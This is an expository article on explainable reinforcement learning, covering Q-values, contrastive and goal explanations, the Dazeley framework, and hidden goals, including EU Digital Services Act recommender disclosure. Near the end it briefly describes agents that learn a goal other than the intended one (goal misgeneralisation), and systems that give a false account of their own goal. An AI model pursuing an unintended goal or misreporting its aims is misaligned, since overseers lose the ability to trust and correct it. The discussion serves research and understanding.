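# Explaining what a reinforcement learning agent is trying to do when its goal is hidden or can change

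## Rewards, goals and explanations in reinforcement learning

Explainable reinforcement learning is a field of artificial intelligence research that studies how to explain to people why a reinforcement learning agent acts as it does. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually favours behaviour that earns higher scores. Engineers have used the method to play Go and Atari games and to drive cars. Training produces a large set of numbers that don't state the agent's goal, so a person watching the agent can see what it does and still not know what it is trying to do. This problem is worst when nobody has told that person the goal, or when the goal can change. According to one influential view in the field, explaining the goal is worth the effort only in these cases.

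### How an agent learns what to do

At each time step, the agent receives a description of its surroundings, called the state, and chooses an available action. The surroundings then change, and the agent receives the new state and a number called the reward. A developer usually writes the reward function, which is the rule that produces this number. The agent's policy, written π, maps states to actions, and training searches for the policy that yields the most reward over time.

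When rewards are added up over time, a reward now and a reward much later need not count the same. Researchers multiply each later reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 on the next step counts in full. The same reward counts as 7.29 if it is delayed by three more steps, and as about 1.2 if it is delayed by twenty more. With γ at 1, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives.

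The Q-value puts these pieces together. It is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. Yau, Russell and Hadfield, in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, use the standard definition, which in slightly tidied notation reads:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k+1}\;\middle|\;s_t=s,\ a_t=a\right]$$

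The sum runs over all future rewards *r*, each multiplied by its discount. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over all possible random outcomes, and the part after the bar gives the starting state and first action. An agent with good Q-values needs no further plan, because it can take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

Nobody hands the agent its Q-values, so it has to estimate them. In Q-learning, the best-known method, the agent corrects an estimate after every step:

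$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\Big(r_{t+1}+\gamma\max_{a}Q(s_{t+1},a)-Q(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

Suppose the old estimate is 4. The agent acts, receives a reward of 1, and lands in a state where its best Q-value is 5. With γ at 0.9, the target for the new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The learning rate α sets how far the agent moves the estimate towards that target. If α is 0.5, it moves halfway, to 4.75. In small problems the estimates fit in a table, while in large ones a neural network outputs either the estimates or the action itself, an approach called deep reinforcement learning.

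### A robot at a junction

A delivery robot is at a junction, with a short, crowded corridor to the left and a long, empty one to the right. It may have a cautious goal, which puts the safety of passers-by ahead of speed, or an urgent goal, which puts early delivery first. The Q-values below are invented for illustration.

| Goal | Q-value of turning left | Q-value of turning right | Robot's choice |
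|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3 | 5 | right |
| Urgent | 6.75 | 5.75 | left |

Only comparisons along a row decide the turn. That 6.75 is larger than 5 has no bearing on either choice, since no robot at the junction ever weighs an urgent left turn against a cautious right one. Nor do the totals reveal much to somebody who can read them. Five beats three, but five of what? (One family of methods splits the total into named parts to answer exactly that.)

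It is easy to confuse this robot's reward function with its goal. The reward function is the scoring rule, which might give points for arriving and deduct them for every second of travel and every bump. The goal is the outcome the behaviour aims at, stated so that a person can understand it, such as a parcel at the right desk with nobody hurt. Neither formula above contains a goal. A developer has one in mind and writes a reward function to express it, but the agent receives only the numerical rewards.

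Speed and safety are objectives, qualities that the robot weighs against each other while it pursues the goal. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) describes a robot that has to tidy a room efficiently and also avoid damaging anything delicate. A subgoal is a stage on the way to the goal. For example, the delivery robot heads for the lift because the lift leads to the desk. A disposition is a temporary condition inside the agent that determines which goal or objective is active. If the robot counts the people ahead and switches to the cautious goal once the count passes a safety threshold, its disposition is having passed that threshold.

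### What people ask, and who is asking

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) drew on more than 250 social science publications about explanation. The finding he emphasizes most to computer scientists is that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. "Why did the robot turn right?" can therefore be several different questions, depending on which alternative the person has in mind. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil, and an answer that addresses both is a contrastive explanation.

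Questioners often leave the foil unstated, but whether an answer is good depends on it. If a robot turns right, "Because the left corridor was crowded" is a good answer for someone who expected it to turn left. It is a poor answer for someone who expected the robot to wait until the crowd had gone, because the crowd is just as good a reason to wait. The foil also makes explaining easier, since a full account of the right turn would have to cover every cause, while a contrastive one needs only what made the robot turn right rather than left.

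Miller reports a classification of foils by the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber. One kind of question contrasts two properties of one object, another contrasts two objects, and a third contrasts the same object at two times. An example of the third kind is "Why did the robot go right this morning and left this afternoon, at the same junction?" A change of goal could explain the difference even if nothing in the corridors had changed.

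What-if questions vary the cause instead of the result. For example, would the robot still have turned right if the left corridor had been empty, or if the parcel had been urgent? The answer to the second question is a goal counterfactual, a statement of which other goal would have led to a different action. Here, the robot would have gone left under the urgent goal.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that "why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?" Ball bearings, for example, are round because people need them to be, while planets are round for no purpose. When someone asks why a reinforcement learning agent did something, an account of its training and Q-values answers "how come?", but only a purpose answers "what for?"

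All these questions concern a single decision. If a person wants to know how the robot behaves in general, a summary of the policy is more useful, for example "it avoids crowded corridors unless the parcel is urgent". Yau and colleagues mention earlier work that rewrites a whole policy as a short program or a chain of abstract states, and they distinguish it from their own, which starts from one state and one action. The two kinds of explanation can disagree because a summary leaves out detail, so it can be right about most junctions but wrong about the one someone is asking about.

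A good answer depends on the explainee, the person who receives it. Developers mostly want to find faults, and they have the patience and access to work through details. Even they need explanations. When AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a surprising 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, the DeepMind researcher David Silver reportedly had no idea why until he had gone through the program's calculations. A user of the delivery robot can't do that, but has to decide whether to rely on the robot or give it other instructions. A bystander in the corridor needs to know quickly where the robot is about to go.

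Miller worries that the people who build explanation methods judge them by their own needs. He argues that the experts who understand a decision-making model best are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. Dazeley and colleagues agree that most of the work amounts to debugging aids, and add that people who merely share a space with an agent will not automatically know its goal.

### Why goals figure so largely in explanations

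People mostly explain what others do by saying what they were trying to achieve. Yau and colleagues credit the psychologist Bertram Malle with an estimate that around 70% of everyday explanations are intent-based. Malle studied explanations of human action, so this figure alone doesn't show how people want a robot's actions explained. But in 1944, when Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen, the viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. Based on this study and later work by de Graaf and Malle, Miller argues that people will expect machines to be explained in the same terms they use for each other.

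In what Dennett calls the intentional stance, an observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them. The stance succeeds if its predictions are correct, and an observer can adopt it before knowing what goes on inside the thing.

People use the everyday vocabulary of belief and desire to model and predict behaviour, and Miller cautions that it may not name the true causes even in humans. It can therefore be applied to a reinforcement learning agent, which contains rewards and estimates but nothing labelled "desire". This also means that a goal explanation can be useful and still be wrong.

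Malle separates reasons, the beliefs and desires a person acted on, from the causal history of those reasons, which includes background factors such as personality, culture and unconscious motives. Miller applies the distinction to planning software. If a program picks one action over another because it costs less, he classes that explanation as causal history, since minimising cost is something like a fixed personality trait of the program. By the same logic, "it turned right because right had the higher Q-value" is causal history, since the same kind of explanation fits every choice such an agent makes. "To get the parcel there without hurting anyone" is a reason because it explains the choice by a goal, and it would not fit every choice.

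The psychologists Gisela Böhm and Hans-Rüdiger Pfister also mapped how the parts of such explanations are connected. Their 2015 network, built from explanations that people actually give, has seven kinds of item, with arrows from cause to effect. A student who has only just passed an exam might say that the exam was too hard (a feature of the thing she faced), that this upset her (a temporary state), and that she therefore aimed only to pass (a goal). The other four kinds are lasting traits, actions, unintended events and outcomes.

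### Levels of explanation and the causal framework

Dazeley and colleagues apply this network to reinforcement learning and combine it with a scale they adapted from the study of animal behaviour. The scale ranks explanations by how much intention they attribute to the agent.

A zero-order explanation covers only the agent's immediate reaction to its input, such as a robot turning right because its camera registered eleven people on the left. A first-order explanation adds the agent's current goal or objective and the disposition behind it, so that the robot turned right because it was making a cautious delivery, having passed its safety threshold. A second-order explanation considers other actors, such as a porter whose trolley was about to block the left corridor. Nth-order explanations concern cultural expectations, such as an understanding in the building that machines leave the short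 corridor to people at lunchtime. Meta-explanations are separate from this scale and describe how the explanation itself was produced.

Dazeley and colleagues sorted the research literature by this scale and rated most of it zero. Yau and colleagues likewise complained that their own field's methods identified what in the surroundings drove an action but left out what the agent expected the action to achieve.

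The causal framework has a place for each kind of cause. Its term "disposition" is easy to misread, because it means a passing condition in the framework but a lasting trait in Böhm and Pfister's network.

| Part of the framework | Böhm and Pfister's term | Level | At the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | stimulus attribute | zero | people in the left corridor |
| Expectation | disposition | Nth | machines should give way to people |
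| Disposition | temporary state | first | safety threshold passed |
| Goal | goal | first | cautious delivery |
| Action | action | zero | right turn |
| Event | event | second | a wheel slips on a wet floor |
| Outcome | outcome | (the thing to explain) | parcel arrives late, nobody hurt |

The arrows are easiest to follow backwards from the outcome. Either an action or an event can cause an outcome, and the difference matters to anyone assigning blame. The parcel may be late because the robot chose the long way or because a wheel slipped. An action always has a goal behind it, and that goal may serve a larger one, as reaching the lift serves delivering the parcel. An explainer can keep moving to the larger goal for as long as the questions continue. Behind the goal is a disposition. According to Dazeley and colleagues, an agent switches goals because its internal priorities shift or because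 it has finished one stage of a larger task, and an explanation can mention either reason.

Perception and expectation both influence the agent's disposition. Perception includes raw sensor readings and whatever the agent infers from them. When several agents work together, a message from another robot counts as an event and may also change the disposition and, through it, the goal.

The longest path at the junction begins when the robot detects a crowd in a building where people expect machines to give way. The number of people passes the safety threshold, which activates the cautious goal, so the robot turns right. The parcel arrives late and nobody is hurt.

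The framework is a proposal. Its authors hope that explanations modelled on human ones will earn more trust, but this is a hypothesis. The arrows show what people cite when they explain behaviour, not what a given program contains. An agent with a plain table of Q-values has no component for expectations or dispositions unless a developer builds one, and without one, an explanation that mentioned them would be false.

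An explainer should not recite the whole causal path either. Miller argues that presenting a causal chain is not the same as explaining, because people pick one or two causes out of many and expect others to do the same. A woman asked about the scratches on her hand says "I tripped" and leaves out her fear of injury and her attempt to break her fall, which her listener can infer. Similarly, "the robot turned right because the left corridor was crowded" goes straight from perception to action, and anyone who knows that the robot is making a cautious delivery fills in the goal without noticing. Someone who believes the parcel is urgent would not infer that goal, and would still be puzzled by the turn after hearing the explanation. For agents with a single preset goal, Dazeley and colleagues also skip the steps between perception and action, using a simplified version of the framework that keeps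 only perception, action and outcome.

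## Whether an agent with one fixed, known goal needs explaining

The simplified framework depends on an argument that Dazeley and colleagues make in one paragraph. In most reinforcement learning research, an agent has one goal that it cannot change, such as picking up the rubbish in a room and putting it in the bin. They argue that nobody needs to be told that such an agent is acting to achieve its goal.

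This is clearly right in part. A person who asks why a lift has stopped at the fourth floor doesn't want to hear that lifts carry people between floors. The philosopher Paul Grice described rules that people follow in conversation, including being relevant, and Miller holds explanations to the same rules. An explanation that only repeats a goal the listener already knows breaks the rule of relevance.

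### The argument, premise by premise

The paragraph contains four premises, which are easier to test apart:

1. The agent has a single preset goal, and it maximises reward in achieving that goal.
2. The explainee knows the goal, or can learn it by watching the agent for a while.
3. With only one goal available, all the agent's actions are directed at it.
4. The agent cannot alter the goal, so no change in its disposition, or in what people expect of it, can affect which goal it pursues.

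Dazeley and colleagues conclude that there is no need to explain that an action serves the goal, because the person receiving the explanation could have worked that out alone. They also conclude that explaining the choice of goal is "relatively meaningless" when there is only one. The simplified framework therefore leaves out goals, dispositions and expectations. It also leaves out events, because standard reinforcement learning does not try to model what lies outside the agent's control.

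The two conclusions need different premises. Whether a goal needs stating depends on what the explainee knows, while whether the agent has a reason for its current goal depends on whether it could have had a different one. Suppose the delivery robot switched between its cautious and urgent goals every hour, on a timetable that everyone in the building had memorised. Naming the current goal would tell them nothing, even though the goal changes. If the robot instead had one unalterable goal that visitors had never heard of, naming it would be useful to them, but it would still make no sense to ask why the robot had picked it.

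Dazeley and colleagues acknowledge that an end-user may not know the preset goal, and write that developers can put its details directly into any explanation of the agent's behaviour. They treat this as a small addition. For a fixed goal it can be, since a developer can write the description once and attach it to every explanation, but this works only if the trained agent pursues the goal that the developer specified, which is not guaranteed. The exception also means that the first conclusion depends on the audience. When the robot makes a turn, its goal needs explaining to a visitor but not to the receptionist, who already knows it.

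Dazeley and colleagues use the simplified framework mainly to sort existing research, most of which concerns single-goal agents. But they advise the field to build more agents with several goals, because it would be worth explaining which goal such an agent is pursuing.

### Three things that "explaining the goal" can mean

Someone who asks for an explanation of an agent's goal may want to know what the goal is, why the agent has it, or how a particular action serves it. At the junction, a new cleaner asks what the robot is trying to do. A tenant asks why anybody wants a robot to deliver parcels when there is a post room downstairs. A woman waiting for her parcel already knows the robot's goal and asks how going the long way round will get the parcel to her desk.

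If the robot has one goal and everybody knows it, the cleaner's question is already answered, but the woman's is not. She finds a detour odd only because she expects the robot to be heading for her desk.

Dazeley and colleagues give the goal component of their full framework two tasks, to identify how the current goal affected the action and to identify why that goal is the current one. If the goal is fixed, the second task is unnecessary. The first still applies, because a fixed goal shapes behaviour just as much as a changeable one. Yet the simplified framework drops the whole component, including both tasks.

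They could fairly reply that they have only moved the question, because the simplified framework still includes explanations of actions. These cover why the agent chose an action, why it did not choose another, how the action affected the outcome, and what earlier behaviour would have led to a different choice. They suggest two ways to explain why the agent chose an action. An explainer can show the path the agent means to follow, as a navigation app draws a route, perhaps next to the best path through the alternative. Or it can state how the action leads to the eventual aim.

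This reply mostly succeeds. The remaining disagreement is about labels, but it has one practical consequence. Dazeley and colleagues classify everything in the simplified framework as zero-order explanation, which by definition attributes no intention to the agent. But an explanation of how an action leads to an eventual aim refers to that aim. If developers used the simplified framework as a specification and built a tool without access to the goal, the tool could report the crowd in the left corridor but could not relate the detour to the goal of reaching the desk.

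### Move 37

AlphaGo is about as clear a real case as there could be of an agent with one fixed goal, to win the game, that everyone watching knew. Its 37th move still surprised both Lee Sedol and the commentators, and Dazeley and colleagues describe it as the move that turned the game in AlphaGo's favour.

"To win" would have been a true but useless answer to why AlphaGo made such an unexpected move, because it would have been equally true of the move the commentators expected. People needed to know what this move did for AlphaGo's chances that the expected one did not. Knowing the goal did not help them work that out, and even David Silver needed the program's calculations to do it.

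The corridor example has the same structure. The robot could have delivered the parcel by turning either way, so its goal can't explain why it turned right, but the crowd on the left can. The goal explains a choice only when the alternative would not have served it. For example, "because it is carrying a parcel" answers "Why did it turn right rather than go back to its charger?", but someone who knew about the parcel would be unlikely to ask.

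Dazeley and colleagues cite move 37 in their introduction as a reason to want explanations from reinforcement learning agents, so they presumably don't think a known goal makes the move self-explanatory. They would class a question about the move as a question about an action. They also observe that when a system says only that its action was a good choice for the goal, the answer is often relatively meaningless, such as that the action was the best, fastest or cheapest. They recommend contrasting the action with an alternative.

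We can't infer from one famous move how often people are puzzled by an agent whose goal they know. In a simple environment, knowing the goal may be enough to explain what the agent does. If a robot is rolling down an empty, straight corridor, anyone who knows that its destination is at the far end can see why. Go has many legal moves on most turns, and their effects may appear a hundred moves later, so any one move is far removed from the goal of winning. The further an action is from the goal in this sense, the more it needs explaining, whether or not the goal is fixed.

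### What a known goal adds, in bits

Claude Shannon's information theory gives this point an exact form. A person's uncertainty about some quantity *X*, called its entropy, is

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

where *p(x)* is the probability the person gives to each possible value. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of somebody who thinks two possibilities equally likely. A person who is certain has an entropy of zero.

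Let *G* be the agent's goal, *A* its next action, and *s* everything the explainee can already see of the situation. The amount that learning the goal would reduce the explainee's uncertainty about the action is the mutual information between them, and it can never exceed the explainee's uncertainty about the goal:

$$I(G;A\mid s)=H(A\mid s)-H(A\mid s,G)\;\le\;H(G\mid s)$$

If the explainee is certain of the goal, the right-hand side is zero. Mutual information cannot be negative, so it is zero too, and stating the goal removes no uncertainty about the action. Dazeley and colleagues are right about this, and it holds for every agent and every action.

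The same formula puts no limit on *H(A | s, G)*, the uncertainty about the action that remains once the goal is known. Suppose someone knows that the robot is delivering a parcel and thinks it has a 70% chance of turning left and a 30% chance of turning right. Their uncertainty is about 0.88 bits, and telling them that the robot is delivering a parcel does not reduce it.

Most requests for an explanation come after the action, when the person knows what the agent did but not why. Suppose the same person has watched the robot turn right and thinks there is a 50% chance that it was avoiding a crowd, a 25% chance that it was avoiding a wet floor, and a 25% chance that its steering is faulty. That is 1.5 bits of uncertainty. The answer "to deliver the parcel" removes none of it, while "because the left corridor was crowded" removes all of it if the person believes it.

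Stating the robot's goal is more useful to someone who doesn't know whether it is cautious or urgent. Suppose that person thinks the two equally likely, and knows that the cautious robot will turn right and the urgent one left. Naming the goal before the turn then removes one full bit of uncertainty, which is enough to settle which way the robot will go. Someone who already knew the goal would learn nothing from the same statement at the same junction, so its value depends on the listener.

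The probabilities in these formulas must be those of the person who actually receives the explanation. A Go player with unlimited time and memory could work out the best move on any board from the rules and the goal alone, and so would need no explanation of a perfect program. Lee Sedol and the commentators could see the whole board but were still surprised, because nobody can do that calculation. Much of what people lack when they know an agent's goal is the reasoning that connects the goal to the action, and they would lack it even if they had every fact.

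A reminder also has no value under the formal treatment, which is too strict. A user may have learned months ago that the robot must deliver parcels without hurting anyone, but not think of it when the robot turns away from her desk. Mentioning the goal would then help her, even though she already knew it. Dazeley and colleagues could accept this as a mild extension of their exception for users who may not know the goal. A user may also know only part of the goal. For example, she may be certain of the destination but unsure how long the robot will delay a delivery to avoid a crowd.

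### Habits and goals

Dazeley and colleagues give another reason to mention goals sparingly. Many reinforcement learning agents are model-free, meaning they learn without representing how their surroundings respond to their actions. Such an agent does not predict the effects of its actions and connect them to a goal. In their view, it is essentially learning a habit, and people are mistaken to think it is trying to achieve something, since it only maximises reward over the long term.

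The difference shows when the surroundings change. Suppose the cautious robot, which is model-free, has Q-values of 3 for turning left and 5 for turning right, and builders wall off the far end of the right-hand corridor. A robot that plans with a map could work out that only the left corridor still leads to the desk, as soon as somebody added the wall to the map. The model-free robot still turns right, because 5 is larger than 3. For simplicity, we can treat the whole corridor as one step and give the failed trip a target of 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the Q-value of turning right then falls to 2.5, so the robot turns left on the next trip without having worked out that the right-hand corridor is a dead end.

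Dazeley and colleagues consider the distinction trivial for most applications, because there is a single goal and the agent learns a habit that achieves it. That is reasonable for running the robot, but the distinction is less trivial for explaining what the robot does. The explanation "It turned right to get to the desk" predicts the robot's behaviour well on ordinary days, but it doesn't describe anything the robot computed, and its prediction fails on the morning after the builders came.

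Knowing the goal also helps less when the agent acts from habit. If the goal is fixed and known, the main thing left to explain is how an action serves it, but a model-free agent stores almost no information about that. Dazeley and colleagues themselves say that, without a model, such agents are hampered in explaining an action in terms of the eventual aim. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021), a review of explanation methods, says that the agent learns which action is better for reaching the goal but no longer has the rationale by the end of training. AlphaGo was easier to explain than most agents because it searched ahead through possible continuations, which left some calculations for Silver to read. A table of Q-values alone would have shown him only which moves had higher values.

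So for a large class of agents, the easiest explanation to produce is one that nobody needs. A developer can attach "in order to deliver the parcel" to every action without extra work, but explaining what the right turn was expected to achieve takes additional methods.

### Who can say why the agent has this goal

The tenant at the junction asked why anybody wants a robot to deliver parcels. That is a different question from why the robot is pursuing its delivery goal at this moment. For an agent with one unalterable goal, the second question has no answer, because no disposition selected the goal and nothing could have selected another. Dazeley and colleagues are right that an explanation there would be close to meaningless. The people who specified the goal and the people who bought the robot can answer the tenant's question.

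An example from Langley (2019), *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, can be adapted to show why this matters. A man drives a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. He speeds, runs red lights and at one point drives on the sidewalk, though he takes care not to hit anyone. He later explains that he thought his friend's life was in danger, and that this took priority over traffic laws and politeness. Langley wants artificial agents that can justify themselves in the same way, by citing their society's rules as well as their own goals.

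The man could be replaced with a driverless ambulance whose single fixed goal is to reach the hospital as fast as it can without a collision. A pedestrian who has had to jump out of its way knows the goal and can see how driving on the sidewalk served it. She wants to know why a vehicle with that goal is on the road at all. "It has no other goal" is true but doesn't address her complaint. A proper answer would explain when saving a life outweighs the safety of people on foot and who decided that, and the ambulance contains none of this information.

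Dazeley and colleagues would probably reply that the pedestrian's question is a good one, but that somebody else should answer it. Their framework concerns the causes of an agent's behaviour that an explanation system could draw on, and a company's deliberations are not among them. If people want the designers' reasons, the designers can publish them or include them in the agent's explanations, as they can with the goal itself. This division of labour seems fair. The tenant need not get his answer from the robot in the corridor, and a notice by the lift might serve him better. But this reply limits the word "meaningless" to the agent's own choice of goal. It also extends the exception for uninformed users from what the preset goal is to the reasons for it.

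Langley makes the broader demand that agents communicate their decisions in ways "that convince us they actually share our aims". Knowing an agent's aim is only a first step towards this, because a person can know the aim without sharing it, as the pedestrian does with the ambulance.

### The wider case for explaining goals

Two years earlier, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) had introduced the term "explainable agency" in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* for an agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. The paper begins with three people who want an explanation: a passenger whose self-driving car takes an unfamiliar turn, a computer game player who wants to understand the purpose of a computer-controlled ally blocking his path, and a commander whose military robot has abandoned a high-priority goal to pursue another one.

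Only the game player needs to be told the goal. The commander's robot has changed its goal, so the argument about fixed goals doesn't apply to it. The passenger presumably chose the destination himself, so he knows the goal, and the car can't replace it. He can still reasonably ask about the turn.

Most of the requirements Langley and colleagues set for an agent concern questions like his. The agent should be able to state which alternatives it considered while planning, why it preferred one, and what it expected from each. It should report its actions in as much or as little detail as the listener needs. Where events departed from the plan, it should explain how it adapted and what it would have done in other circumstances. It should explain all of this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar. Almost all of these requirements would apply unchanged to a robot with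 one goal that everybody knew.

Dazeley and colleagues could answer that this describes a different kind of machine. Langley and colleagues assume an agent that searches for plans and remembers the options it considered, and a typical single-goal reinforcement learning agent does neither. Langley accepts the difference, but for him the fact that a model-free agent has little to report is an argument against using it where people will want reasons. He wants genuine insight into why an agent acted, rules out plausible stories made up afterwards, and says opaque policies learned from large amounts of data "will not suffice". His case also partly relies on a prediction that people will find explanations built on plans more familiar and easier to understand, but he offers no experiment to show it.

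In his own example of a good explanation, a self-driving car that is asked why it took a certain route should be able to say that the route had few lights and stop signs and was still reasonably short. The answer leaves out the destination because the passenger already knows it, and explains only the route.

Sado and colleagues make a more general case that does not depend on the goal being changeable, since it covers agents given their goals by people as well as agents that generate their own. They argue that explanations help users form a theory of mind of the agent, which is a working idea of its beliefs, goals and future actions. Users with a better theory of mind understand what the agent can and cannot do, which should make them safer and more confident and should prevent some failures. This is a good reason to explain single-goal agents, but a weaker reason to tell users a goal they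 already know.

One reviewed method is an interface for people who supervise robots, which presents information in three stages. The operator first sees the robot's current goal, state and intended action, then its reasoning and the limitations it is taking into account, and finally its projection of what will happen, including the chance of failure. If the goal is fixed and the operator knows it, all the information on the display except the goal still changes.

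Another method in the review, Korpan and Epstein's WHY-Plan, deals with a case very close to the robot at the junction. It answers a person who asks why a robot's planned route goes the way it does. One of its answers reads, "Although a somewhat shorter route exists, I think mine is a lot less crowded". The method compares what the robot's planner is minimising (here, crowds) with what the questioner seems to have in mind (here, distance). Both routes end in the same place, which the answer leaves out. Dazeley and colleagues could object, partly correctly, that a robot which balances crowds against distance has several objectives and so falls outside their simplified framework. But that leaves them with a narrow claim, since few robots that share a building with people have arriving as their only objective.

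Johnson's Debrief, an older system, gives their position more support. It explained the decisions of a simulated pilot who had flown a patrol mission. After the mission, it recalled the situation in which the pilot had made a decision and replayed the decision in altered versions of that situation. If removing a factor changed the decision, the system counted that factor as critical and included it in the explanation. At the junction, the same procedure would show that the robot turns left if the crowd is removed, but still turns right if the crowd stays and the parcel is made lighter. The explanation would therefore mention the crowd but not the parcel's weight. Because the procedure only needs to run the decision again, it could work even on a robot that had learned a habit. It identifies what the robot responded to without mentioning a goal, which is consistent with the simplified framework.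 That may be a complete answer for someone who knows where the parcel is going and can see why a crowd matters, but it would not have been one for the people watching move 37, who could already see every stone on the board and needed to know what the move was leading to.

Part of Dazeley and colleagues' claim holds. If an agent has exactly one goal and cannot change it, nothing within the agent explains why it has that goal rather than another. If the person receiving the explanation also knows the goal and has it in mind, telling them that an action serves the goal adds nothing to what they know. The need to explain how the action serves the goal remains in both cases, and that explanation has to draw on the goal even when it doesn't need to name it.

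## What it means for a goal to be hidden, and from whom

Dazeley and colleagues' argument for leaving goals out of explanations assumes that the person receiving the explanation knows the agent's goal or can learn it by watching the agent. When that assumption fails, the goal is hidden from that person, even if others know it, and the remedy depends on who else, if anyone, does know it.

The specified goal is the one the developers meant the reward function to express. The pursued goal is the one that best explains what the trained agent does, including in situations unlike those it was trained in. Developers hope the two are the same.

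| Case | Why the user does not know the pursued goal | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated | Nobody has mentioned it | the developers, or anyone they have told |
| Withheld | The developers or owners know it and keep it back | the owners, or a regulator with the power to ask |
| Unknown | The agent learned something else, and the developers have not noticed | people who test the agent in new situations or examine its network |
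| Misreported | The system composes its own account of its goal, and the account is false | people who can check the account against other evidence |

### A goal nobody has mentioned

The new cleaner at the junction doesn't know what the delivery robot is for, but a receptionist could tell her in a sentence, or she could read it on a label on the robot.

Watching a robot reveals its goal only if the watcher sees situations in which the possible goals lead to different actions. If she works at night, she sees only empty corridors. The cautious robot turns right because of the crowd on the left, so with no crowd it takes the short corridor, as the urgent robot does. However long she watches at night, she can't tell which goal the robot has.

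An explanation for her therefore has to include the part of the goal that she can't observe, such as how much delay the robot accepts to keep people safe. "It delivers parcels" is true but could mislead her, because she might assume that the robot always hurries and jump out of its way at lunchtime. A label like this can also go out of date when somebody changes the software.

### A goal the owner keeps back

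Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products a person sees next. Only some of them use reinforcement learning, but in every case users see the choices, while the company knows what it built the system to achieve. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act governs how much the company must reveal about that goal.

Article 27 of the Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires online platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. These must explain why the system suggests certain information, including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms must also describe any options for changing the parameters, and if there are several, let users switch between them at any time. Micro and small enterprises are generally exempt. Platforms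 that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large must also offer an option that does not rely on profiling. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) add that platforms should present such options equally and not nudge people towards the one that uses profiling.

Main parameters probably do not amount to a goal. The law firm Freshfields gives watch history, time spent, location and user ratings as examples, and notes that platforms need not list every parameter. The system responds to these things, so they are more like the crowd in the left corridor than the parcel at the desk. Suppose two video services both rank mainly by watch history. One uses it to predict which video will keep a user watching longest, and the other to predict which video she will later be glad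 to have seen. Their published parameters could be identical. "Time spent" is even more ambiguous, because it could be evidence of what a user likes or the quantity the system is built to increase.

The duty to give reasons comes closer to requiring platforms to state a goal. Watch history outweighs location because it better predicts what the system is meant to achieve, so a complete reason would have to include that aim. But a platform could write that watch history helps it show relevant content, without saying what showing it is meant to achieve. The Act's preamble describes the design of very large platforms as "generally optimised to benefit their often advertising-driven business models", but Article 27 does not expressly oblige any platform to state that goal.

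*Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) distinguishes independent advice from fifteen other objectives that may guide a platform's recommendations, including commercial and strategic objectives and others related to influence, welfare or integrity. A user who assumed that the platform had just one of these sixteen objectives, and thought them all equally likely, would have four bits of uncertainty. If the parameters published in the terms and conditions were compatible with only eight of the objectives, reading them would remove one bit.

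A list of parameters can leave out their order of priority, which reveals more about the goal than the list does. A dispute over TikTok illustrates this. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* reports a preliminary finding that the feed violates the Act by drawing users into "rabbit holes" of similar content. According to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*, the Commission found that the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of users' stated wish to see less of something. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", as Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports. The finding concerns how TikTok assessed and reduced risks, rather than what it disclosed under Article 27, and the Commission has not confirmed it. If it is right, a user could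 know that the feed takes account of her viewing, her likes and her "not interested" clicks, and still not know which signal takes priority when they conflict.

One reason platforms withhold such information is privacy. Explaining why a user sees a particular video may reveal something about the other people whose viewing the system compared with hers. This is a reason to be careful when explaining single recommendations, but it hardly applies to the goal of the whole system, which is not a fact about any user.

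Gaming is a more serious worry. A creator who knows exactly how a feed measures success can score well without the quality the score is meant to measure, for instance by dragging out a video so that people wait for the ending. This justifies keeping the exact weights confidential. But a creator who learns only that the feed favours videos people are glad to have seen can do little with that knowledge except make such videos. Gaming becomes a serious worry again if the goal is viewing time itself, because the goal is then almost the same as the measurement.

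Companies also want to protect trade secrets from competitors, and here the Act treats regulators and researchers differently from the public. In the Council of the EU text, very large platforms must explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their recommender systems to regulators who ask. If vetted researchers request data, a platform may object that access would endanger trade secrets or the security of its service, but it must propose another way to provide what they need. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) treats this side of the Act as the important one and stresses oversight bodies and what it calls vertical transparency. Disclosure to regulators answers the trade-secret objection fairly well, since a regulator can learn the goal without a competitor learning it. But the user, who has to decide whether to follow the recommendation, still doesn't know the goal.

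### When the agent has learned something else

In the unstated and withheld cases, the developers can choose to reveal the goal. But they know only the reward function for certain, and an agent can learn to pursue a different goal from the one that function was meant to express. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

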